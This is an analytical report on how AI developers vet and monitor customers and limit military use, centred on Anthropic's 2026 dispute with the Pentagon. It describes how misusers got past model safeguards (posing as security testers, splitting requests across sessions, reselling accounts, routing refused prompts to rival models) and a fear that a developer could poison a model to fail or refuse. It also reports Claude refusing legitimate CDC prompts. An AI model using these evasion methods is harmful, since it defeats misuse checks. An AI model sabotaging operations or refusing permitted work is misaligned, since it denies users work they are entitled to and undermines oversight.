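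Staff may be just as poorly informed when managers refuse work. One of Widder and Nafus's interviewees learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts over ethical concerns. He agreed with the decision but wished staff had been able to take part in it. Employees who never hear how managers weigh such cases can't easily judge whether managers will weigh the next one properly.

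Need-to-know rules make objections less likely because fewer people know enough to object, even though everyone on the project contributes to it. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes a related effect, in which accountability can become so diluted across teams and levels of management that nobody is answerable for a bad outcome.

On classified work, need-to-know rules have the force of law. According to Anthropic's complaint, some of its employees have government security clearances. They may learn things about military use that they cannot tell their colleagues. A cleared employee who left over a classified use would have to keep the reason secret, as Rotblat did.

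### Claude and the capture of Nicolás Maduro

In early January 2026 American forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. The following month Axios reported, citing two sources, that the military had used Claude during the operation as well as in preparing for it (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*). Axios could not confirm what Claude did. The military had previously used Claude to analyse satellite images and intelligence.

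Anthropic trained Claude, and Amazon's cloud for top-secret work and Palantir's software platform made it available on classified systems. Albergotti reports that this is how Claude came to be on the screens of officials monitoring the raid, though he thinks it played no meaningful role. Mathews (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products*, quotes Karp on his company's position: "It's our stack that runs the LLMs", meaning that Palantir's software runs the language models.

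Accounts differ on whether Anthropic asked about the raid afterwards. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) cites a senior administration official who said that an Anthropic executive had contacted a Palantir executive to ask whether Claude had been used. The official said the question came "in such a way to imply that they might disapprove", because people had been shot. Albergotti, relying on a senior Defense Department official, reports that the subject came up at a regular check-in between the two companies, and that the Palantir executive inferred disapproval and told the Pentagon. SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* reports that, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources, an Anthropic employee had asked a Palantir counterpart *how* the military had used the model.

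Anthropic called the account given to Albergotti "false". Its spokesperson said the company had not discussed the use of Claude in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated the denial to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in person on 24 February, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026).

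The two sides contradict each other on whether Anthropic expressed concern, but their accounts may be closer than they sound. Anthropic makes an exception for technical discussions, so somebody could have mentioned the raid in one, and a Palantir executive could have heard disapproval in a neutral question. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, writes that Anthropic has described the inquiry as routine, which would be an admission that there was one. None of the accounts quotes the question itself, and Karp declined to describe his company's conversations, so the evidence does not settle the matter.

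Anthropic would have had reason to ask about the raid. According to Gioino (2026), in *Trump team livid about Dario Amodei’s principled stand*, Anthropic's terms also ruled out "lethal" or "kinetic" military uses, so Claude would probably have broken them by playing a direct part in the gunfire. Anthropic's complaint names only two restrictions that it would not give up, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On either reading, the company would need to know what Claude had done to judge whether the military had kept to its terms.

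In April, Anthropic told a federal appeals court that once the Pentagon had put Claude into use, the company had no visibility into it, no technical means of controlling it and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). In a sworn declaration described by AIChief, Thiyagu Ramasamy of Anthropic said the company could not see what government users typed and that only the Pentagon could install a changed version of Claude. Yet in February, a source familiar with the discussions had told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had always complied with its usage policy. If Ramasamy is right, that confidence rested on what the Pentagon and Palantir had told the company, or on trust.

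Pentagon officials talked more about what Anthropic could do than about what it could see. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said on a podcast that he had worried the software might go down, or refuse a request, in the middle of the next operation. He also worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model" by training it to fail. A developer could build refusals or sabotage into a model before delivery, without a view of the network, and so influence how the model behaves in operations the developer knows nothing about. Michael's fears and Anthropic's statements to the court can therefore both be reasonable.

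A developer in this position that wants to know about an end use has to ask the integrator or the customer. The officials say that Anthropic did ask, and that the question alarmed the Pentagon. Michael said he took the matter to Hegseth and that it was a "whoa moment" for the department's leaders, who realised how much they depended on one supplier. At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that no company could object to individual uses. The supply-chain risk label came out of the wider quarrel over Anthropic's red lines, but other suppliers will have noticed that asking about one operation, or merely being reported to have asked, could count against them.

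### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead, including scores of children. Amnesty International counted more than 150 dead, at least 120 of them children. Several investigations concluded that the weapon was probably an American-made Tomahawk missile, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026).

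American commanders were choosing targets with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which uses Claude and other AI tools to propose targets, rank them and match them with weapons. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It is not publicly known whether Claude played any part in choosing this target. When reporters asked whether AI had played a role in the strike, Central Command declined to comment because its investigation was still open.

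Amodei told Bloomberg in June that Anthropic had no access and didn't "know exactly how these models were used." He said the strike had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision, and that he thought this principle "was obeyed here." The Next Web objected that he could not know this without knowing how the military had used the model.

That objection is right about this strike. Amodei may have had good grounds for believing that the Maven system requires a person to approve each target, and a supplier can check a rule about the system's design beforehand. But the rule doesn't establish that anybody looked carefully at the target in Minab. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Many officers can review targets at the same time, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each one, but it is a reason to want the records. Jack Shanahan,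 the retired general who created Project Maven, has warned that adding Claude to the system could weaken the role of human judgement.

The military holds those records. According to Amnesty International USA, the Senate Armed Services Committee has approved a defence bill that would restrict Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the investigation. An Anthropic engineer without a security clearance who wonders whether her work helped to select the school has to wait for that release like everyone else.

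## How AI companies check who is using their models

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can learn far more about its customers than Anthropic could learn about the strike on Minab. Business customers often reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive answers. Every request comes from an account, so the developer can ask who holds the account, examine how they use it and close it. Developers borrowed this practice and its name, *know-your-customer* (KYC), from banking.

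### The banking model

Criminals need bank accounts to move money, so governments make banks check who opens them. In 2016 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, set out the duties of American banks in a rule on customer due diligence. If a furniture importer applies for an account, for example, the bank confirms the company's identity from official documents. It then looks for the real owners, because a criminal can hide behind a company in someone else's name. The rule defined these as anyone who held at least 25% of the company, plus one person who controlled it. The bank also asks what the account is for, so that it knows roughly what payments to expect.

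After that, the bank watches the account. If the importer begins sending large round sums to firms that sell no furniture, an investigator looks into it and may have to file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN. The law forbids the bank to tell the importer about the report. The bank asks about purpose so that it can compare the answer with what the importer later does, and it can do this without knowing for certain whether the importer is honest.

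A developer has better information for that comparison, because a request to a model often describes the work itself, while a payment shows an amount and two names. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation whose members asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed their own security precautions.

### The export control standard

American exporters have a lighter duty. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, publishes its own "Know Your Customer" guidance. Many export rules depend on whether the seller knew about a forbidden end use. Under the regulations, knowledge includes awareness that such a use is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness if a seller consciously disregards the facts or deliberately avoids them.

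The guidance lists "red flags", such as a buyer who is reluctant to say what a product is for or who orders equipment that does not fit its business. An exporter that sees no red flag can generally take the customer's word, but one that sees a red flag has to ask questions before shipping. Banks, by contrast, have to check every account for suspicious activity.

BIS also warns companies not to "self-blind" by cutting off information that would normally reach them, and says that what one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge. It advises companies to make sure responsible senior officials can evaluate what employees know. Engineers have no corresponding right to that information, so a company can comply fully even if only its export lawyers know who the customer is.

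In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a red flag about cloud providers that help train an advanced AI model for a company if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in certain countries, according to the entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals. The government has since rolled the rule back. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that an older rule on advanced chips survives. Since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to sell such chips to companies with headquarters in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that this covers their subsidiaries anywhere in the world, so a chip seller has to find out who owns its customer.

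### Countries, owners and identity documents

AI developers first screen customers by country. OpenAI lists the countries and territories where it supports its API, and it may block accounts that use the API elsewhere. Google publishes a similar list for Gemini, and Anthropic has one too. In September 2025, Anthropic also stopped serving any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by entities in restricted countries such as China, wherever that organisation operates. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* reports that Anthropic wanted to close a loophole through which foreign parent companies could pass its technology to military or intelligence users. A joint venture with a 49% Chinese shareholder would pass this ownership test, although a bank applying the 25% rule would have looked at who owned that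 shareholder.

OpenAI and Anthropic ask for identity documents only in some cases. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* explains that a business may have to give its legal name, address, registration or tax number and intended use of the service before it can use certain models or features. OpenAI may check these details against official records. An individual shows a physical government-issued ID and may have to take a selfie, and each person can verify only one account or organisation. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes much the same process. Persona, an identity-checking company, collects and holds the images, and Anthropic can look at them when needed, for example to review an appeal.

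These checks establish that a real person or company holds the account. Apart from OpenAI's question about intended use, they reveal little about what the customer will do with the model.

### Vetted access for cyber and biology work

Developers ask much more about purpose when the same request could come from a defender or an attacker. A hospital's security team may need to prove that a weakness in its own server is exploitable, and a thief would ask for the same proof. If the model refuses both, the hospital loses a useful tool. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore kept stricter safety filters for the public and loosened them for customers they have vetted.

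Anthropic runs three levels of access for security work, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms as of October 2026.

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming weaknesses | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
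| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests and the tools for them | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Every applicant describes its security work and how it will use Claude. For Red Team access, a company's in-house testers must also confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and offer evidence of skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted report from an earlier test. Anthropic reviews Specialized applications together with the US government. Approval normally covers only an organisation's own security work, so a firm that wants to use Claude for its clients must apply again for each service. Anthropic requires most participants to let it keep their data so that people can review activity that automated systems have flagged.

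OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels, Blue for defensive work and Red for advanced testing. Only organisations can normally apply for Red. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a "Know Your Business" check by Persona, after which OpenAI judges for itself whether the applicant is suitable. OpenAI forbids customers to resell the access or use it on behalf of outsiders, and limits them to systems they own or have explicit permission to test. It also warns that a purchase does not guarantee approval.

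Biology programmes work in a similar way. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* asks applicants about their organisation and proposed uses. The first customers approved for a life sciences model that OpenAI launched in April 2026 included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

A developer can also limit what a customer receives. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access to a model, where a malicious user can try to steer it. Some security products therefore run Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, in the background and give the user only a suggested patch or an alert. The developer can then worry less about whether customers are truthful, because the product does only one job.

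### Monitoring, investigation and bans

Once a customer has an account, software scans its requests for signs of misuse. Google's published terms for the Gemini API in 2025 allowed it to keep prompts and answers for 55 days for this purpose. Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team investigates suspicious activity, tries to identify who is behind it and bans the accounts, according to the company's *Threat Intelligence*. Some leads come from outside the company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation of scammers in Cambodia that began with a tip from WhatsApp.

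Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026, up from 690,000 in the same months of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025). These totals are a poor measure of how many dangerous people Anthropic stopped, because they cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, and one operator can create thousands of accounts.

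Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. About one appeal in nine succeeded. The reversed bans were 0.4% of all bans, but the share of bans that were mistaken could be higher, since some wrongly banned users will have given up without appealing.

Investigators examine far fewer accounts in detail. Anthropic (2026) analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail to assess thoroughly. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counted over 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024.

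Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, gives the most detailed account of what people use AI models for. Its cases include Russian espionage against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They also include a network of fake dating apps that held conversations with at least 25,000 people in two weeks, and six projects that developed weapons or gathered information and supplies for them.

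In one case in the report, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Filters blocked many of their requests but missed others. Before Anthropic banned them, the group test-fired a rocket and built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude. The rocket test appears to have failed.

Such reports show that monitoring finds serious misuse that a check at sign-up would have missed. They can't show what share of misuse monitoring finds, because nobody knows how much went unnoticed. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says it selects the most notable and novel activity.

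### What the law requires of developers

Much of this screening is voluntary. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a law requiring companies that rent out the computing power needed to train advanced models to identify customers above a certain threshold of computing power, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the US government. The government would set the threshold and adjust it over time. Egan and Heim argued that this would be more precise than restricting chip sales, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, while an exported chip is hard to get back.

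The Commerce Department (2024) proposed a related rule in January 2024 that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. According to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*, providers would also have had to tell the government when foreigners used their services to train large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. The proposal also applied to the providers' foreign resellers. Because it was aimed at companies that rent out computers, it would have done little about customers who only send requests to a finished model.

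The Commerce Department's proposed know-your-customer rule for AI cloud services was based on two executive orders, one of which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A March 2025 copy of AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) still listed the rule as a proposal.

In June 2026 the government used export law to order Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could not block only those users at short notice, so on 12 June it cut off every customer. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the order relied on rules about military-intelligence uses in specific countries but applied to every foreign person regardless of country or end use, which was unprecedented. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

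The Commerce Department withdrew the controls after a review with Anthropic, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The controls still gave developers a reason to collect more information about their users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls based on nationality.

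In late 2026, American developers still had older, more general legal duties. Sanctions law bars them from serving certain people, companies and governments, and export rules restrict them from knowingly supporting some foreign weapons and military-intelligence work. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which can include misuse, but it does not specify how to check customers. None of these laws requires developers to ask ordinary business customers what they want a model for.

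### False purposes and borrowed accounts

A customer can give its real name but lie about its purpose, or truthfully state a purpose that is dangerous. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 depended on its operators posing as legitimate security testers. Anthropic believed a Chinese state body sponsored them. The operators targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic uncovered the campaign by investigating their accounts' activity.

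Anthropic says some misuse is hard to spot because each request looks ordinary on its own. A procurement manager in Moscow, for example, used Claude to find suppliers, compare prices and draft emails for goods that probably went to Russian government and defence customers. Members of the Yemeni group split their work across many sessions so that no single session revealed the whole programme.

Checking users is harder still in biology, because their identity and stated purpose can both be genuine. Anthropic found working scientists using Claude for research on dangerous viruses and toxins. Most of this research had some plausible medical value, and Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. Researchers may also not know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic cites the Soviet Biopreparat programme, which aimed to produce biological weapons and employed thousands of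 scientists, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. If a developer had asked them how their work would be used, many would have honestly given the wrong answer.

Anthropic concludes that filters alone cannot separate good uses from bad ones in such fields, and that vetted access is the only safe way to offer the strongest biological capabilities. Vetting gives a developer better evidence because outsiders can examine an institution's record, but a Biopreparat laboratory with respectable scientists and a civilian name might have passed.

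Checking an account holder's identity does not show who is using the model if the account holder resells access. In countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, intermediaries open accounts under false identities and resell access to them. One account that Anthropic investigated was serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, including someone who used it to draft a grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. Anthropic also describes a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access through American servers. The platform hid their prompts by using a service with zero data retention, and it sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the operator's accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days.

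Large companies use the same methods. According to Anthropic, the Chinese technology company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training material for its own models. When Anthropic banned those accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to another set. The Chinese developer Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude. One of these customers, which Anthropic says was probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of a particular person for analysis. That customer believed it was using Moonshot's model, so even a truthful answer to a know-your-customer question would not have mentioned Claude.

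Criminals can also bypass the checks by stealing a customer's API key, the secret code that identifies the customer's software to the developer. In one case, criminals used a company's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Any check on the company would have approved it, because it was an honest business.

Developers that publish a model's weights have no accounts to check. A customer banned by one company can download such a model, and some users already combine downloaded models with hosted ones. A Chinese user who was building software to plan attacks on air defences, for example, ran a model on an internal network alongside Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that others spread their work over several companies' services, so no single developer sees the whole operation. Developers therefore share some findings with one another. A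 strict check by one company may still slow customers down or push them to weaker models. Anthropic's filters, for example, confined a bird flu researcher to the company's least capable models.

### What the checks cost honest users

Much of the burden of these checks falls on security researchers, small companies and people in excluded countries. To use some features of Claude, a person may have to send a passport and a selfie to a company they did not choose. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some users worried about what would happen to the data. Anthropic says it collects only the verification data it needs and does not train models on it. The data may still be sensitive, especially for a journalist or dissident whose account also holds their questions to Claude.

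A refusal can be hard to challenge. OpenAI says that nobody can manually override its verification results and that it does not give further details about a decision. In 2026 it removed vetted access from some individual security researchers because of a fault in its process. It apologised and asked them to apply again, but did not promise to restore their access. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions, whatever the applicant's record.

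Established organisations can more easily supply the evidence that developers ask for. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can get Anthropic's Red Team access only if it has been in business for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. These requirements are sensible for a tool that could help someone break into a bank's computer systems, but a well-funded spy agency can set up a respectable company more easily than an independent researcher in Lagos can collect the certificates.

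### Who inside the company sees the findings

The investigators who carry out these checks refuse customers as part of their job. A ban stops a customer from using the model through the banned account, which is the kind of veto Google's protesters asked for. But investigators can veto only what the usage policy forbids, and they enforce the company's judgement of a customer, which may differ from their own.

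Most engineers have no such role. Anthropic's investigators pass their findings to the colleagues who improve its filters, who will learn which kinds of misuse to look for. The investigators also share findings with governments and other companies where appropriate, and publish reports. An engineer who trains the model can learn far more about weapons work from the published report than most of the people Widder and Nafus interviewed knew about their own customers.

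An employee who reads her company's threat reports will learn only about customers who broke the rules. Claude's part in choosing targets in Iran would not belong in such a report, because Anthropic's chief executive thought the military had followed the company's policy. Employees who object to a use that their company permits therefore learn little from know-your-customer (KYC) checks, even if the checks work well.

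Companies have good reasons to keep individual cases within a small team, since an accusation may be mistaken and a leak could warn a criminal. But if only ten reviewers knew about a troubling but permitted customer, and each had the 2% chance of objecting assumed earlier, there would be only an 18% chance that any of them would object.

Vetted access programmes produce the records that would be most useful to other staff, because applicants declare their purposes in writing. Outsiders sometimes see part of this information. eNCA (2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI limited the first release of new models to a group of trusted partners at the US government's request and gave the authorities the partners' names, although OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default. A developer could give its employees a summary without names, showing how many organisations it had approved in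 each field, what they said they would do and why it had turned others away. Employees could then question the company's rules without reading anyone's prompts. The summary would be only as reliable as the applicants' statements, unless it also reported how often monitoring had shown those statements to be false.

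## What a company can refuse by contract and by design

A developer can ban an account only while the model runs on computers the developer controls. When it supplies a copy for a classified network, it has to refuse harmful uses in advance, either in the contract or in how it builds the model and the surrounding software.

### How the two kinds of refusal work

Most developers publish a *usage policy*, a list of things customers may not do with the model, and customers accept it when they sign up. A few items may be *red lines*, uses the company says it will not support on any terms. A government or a large company can usually negotiate its own policy.

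Suppose a contract forbids mass surveillance, and the customer uses the model to search the phone records of 10,000 people. Unless the supplier can monitor the system or audit the customer's records, it is unlikely to find out. If it finds out, the two sides may disagree about whether 10,000 people counts as "mass". Even if the supplier wins that argument, it needs a right to suspend the service or end the contract, and a practical means of doing so. Without these powers, the prohibition can still give the customer's lawyers a reason to object, but it depends on the customer's honesty.

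Refusal by design doesn't depend on the customer's honesty. If a developer trains a model to decline certain requests, every copy of the model includes that training. The developer can update the separate filters around the model, often called classifiers, without retraining the model, but only on machines the developer can access.

Both kinds of safety filter work best when the harm is visible in the request, as with a request for a nerve gas recipe. They are poorly suited to catching autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the two uses in dispute in 2026. A request to mark every truck in a set of photographs might come from a relief agency or from a unit choosing targets, and the photographs don't show whether a person will check the answer before anybody fires. A question about one person looks the same whether the customer asks it about five people or five million, and only somebody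 who can see all the requests can tell the difference.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Rita Lin, the federal judge who heard Anthropic's lawsuit in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes limits on Claude by contract and by design. The commercial version has a usage policy, trained-in behaviour, and safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, kept only a limited monitor that gave each prompt a risk score. Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitor could not block anything. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy for the Pentagon, which Lin called "a purely contractual limit".

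Strict filters also get in the way of legitimate customers. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. Government lawyers later cited the episode repeatedly against the company, although Lin found no sign that the agency thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or even carelessly.

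### Four agreements compared

Suppliers seldom publish their government contracts in full. What is known of these four comes from court findings, company statements and press reports.

| Agreement | Uses it rules out | Who controls the safety filters | What the supplier can do about a forbidden use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, until February 2026 | Lethal autonomous warfare, mass surveillance of Americans | Anthropic trains each version, and the Pentagon tests it before use | Protest, or withhold the next version |
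| OpenAI and the Pentagon, February 2026 | Mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, high-stakes automated decisions (OpenAI's account) | OpenAI (its own account) | Detect it and block it with filters that OpenAI runs |
| Google and the Pentagon, April 2026 | None in binding words, according to critics | Google, which must reportedly change them when the government asks | Nothing, if the use is lawful |
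| Google, Amazon and Israel (Project Nimbus), 2021 | Whatever the companies' general terms forbid | Not public | Reportedly, it may not suspend or deny service |

Anthropic's terms were less restrictive than the dispute over them suggests. Its policy for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic had different reasons for the two remaining prohibitions. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, though a better model might remove that objection. It objected to mass surveillance because it thought AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, a problem that a better model would make worse.

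OpenAI signed its agreement on 27 February 2026. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) quotes the central clause, which lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law and with established safety and oversight protocols. OpenAI's three red lines are the uses in the table, and it gives "social credit" systems as an example of a high-stakes automated decision. It relies mainly on design to enforce these limits. It supplies the model only through the cloud and keeps "full discretion over our safety stack", meaning its filters and related software. It says that staff with security clearances stay involved and that it will not supply models with the "guardrails off".

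If that description is accurate, OpenAI has a means of seeing and stopping forbidden uses on a classified network, which Anthropic lacked. OpenAI argues that a cloud-only service also keeps its models off "edge devices", such as a drone that carries its own computer, where they might control a weapon directly. But a model in the cloud could still draw up the drone's target list. The filters also have to recognise a forbidden use from the requests alone, which is hard for the reasons above.

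OpenAI has published only part of the contract. The Intercept (2026) reported in March that the company did not provide specific contract language when asked, and that after widespread criticism Altman said it had negotiated stricter terms. Records released later include an amendment of 27 February with a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) found no such section in the documents for Google or xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Google and xAI may still have one, because the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks.

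The same amendment allows OpenAI engineers to work inside military commands and help personnel use the system. Those engineers may learn more about end uses than anyone else at the company. Earlier contracts, which all four developers signed in July 2025, also allowed the Pentagon to brief them on military missions and threats. A supplier can therefore learn a good deal about what its customer is doing, although it may not be allowed to tell most of its staff.

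Google had asked for firmer terms than it got. In mid-April it sought a ban on domestic mass surveillance and on fully autonomous weapons without human oversight, according to the OECD's *Google Negotiates Pentagon Deal for Gemini AI with Safeguards* (2026). The contract it signed that month reportedly says that the AI "should not be used for" such purposes without appropriate human oversight. In Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, points out that "should not", unlike "shall not", places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon.

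The contract also denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to TokenFeed's *Google gives the Pentagon its AI with a polite note attached*, which relays a report in The Information based on one anonymous source. Turner, the DeepMind researcher who later resigned, also said publicly that Google "can't veto usage" and had committed to modify its safety filters when the government asked (Fortune, 2026). Bullock reads this as a duty to remove any technical safeguard that blocks a lawful purpose. If he is right, Google gave up the ability to refuse both by contract and by design in one agreement. Google said it remained committed to the "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight, as quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*.

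Google and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli government under Project Nimbus, whose terms are reportedly even stricter for the suppliers. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that the companies may not suspend or deny service to Israeli agencies, even if the agencies break the companies' own terms. A government that keeps its records on foreign companies' machines understandably fears that political pressure could lead those companies to cut off its service. But the clause also means that if a Google employee found proof of a forbidden use and convinced all her managers, they would still have no right to stop it.

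### "Any lawful use"

In a memorandum on AI strategy on 9 January 2026, Hegseth told the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. The instruction came under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". The blog longform.social quotes a further instruction to obtain models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

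An "any lawful use" clause lets the customer do anything with the model that the law allows. In practice the Pentagon's own lawyers decide most questions about what is lawful, and a court may never see a classified use. If Congress or the president loosened a restriction on surveillance, the clause would allow the newly legal surveillance too, whereas a contract that specifically prohibited it would still do so.

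The two approaches differ most where the law is old. Suppose an agency may lawfully read public posts, buy commercial records and look at footage from public cameras. An analyst working by hand could follow a few people this way. A general-purpose model could do it for a whole city, and each step might still be lawful. Anthropic wanted a contract term to cover the gap until the law caught up. The Pentagon says closing it is Congress's job. In late April 2026, Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) described Congress as far from passing any limits on military AI.

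The clause does have an advantage for the customer. Soldiers already have to follow the laws of war and their commanders' orders. If each of eight suppliers added its own red lines, an officer using a system built from several models would also have to know every supplier's terms and guess how each company would interpret them. Under one legal standard, the officer can ask a military lawyer what is allowed.

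### A model that rarely refuses

Loosening a contract has little effect if the model still refuses requests the contract now allows. One version of OpenAI's agreement, in records The Intercept obtained by suing the Pentagon, required the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". It defined them as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates".

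OpenAI and the Pentagon say this document was a draft. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the company rejected the wording and the Pentagon agreed to remove it. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and days later said it was not the final version. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded form of this version. The 27 February agreement has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out its text.

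The records do not show what OpenAI finally agreed to, but they do show what the Pentagon wanted, since OpenAI says the department proposed the wording. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably meant little or no safeguards. The wording also has a milder reading. Intelligence analysts read about bombs and killings all day, and a model that refused to handle such material would be useless to them, which is why Anthropic also trained Claude Gov to refuse less. The two readings differ in which refusals remain, and a target for the overall refusal rate does not distinguish pointless refusals from important ones.

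Khlaaf was equally uneasy about private companies setting the limits, because she saw these matters of warfare as the obligations of states.

### The ultimatum to Anthropic

The Pentagon first asked Anthropic to accept all lawful uses of Claude in the autumn of 2025, during talks about using it on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for AI tools. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions. From December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, traded emails and draft wording. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

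Both sides also argued in public. One official acknowledged that the fight was a useful way for the Pentagon to set the tone for negotiations with OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). A source told Axios that xAI had already accepted "all lawful use" at any classification level. Officials conceded that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive.

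At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it did not, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might take the contradictory step of invoking the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires.

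Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that depended on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted that the company was trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He announced the supply-chain designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

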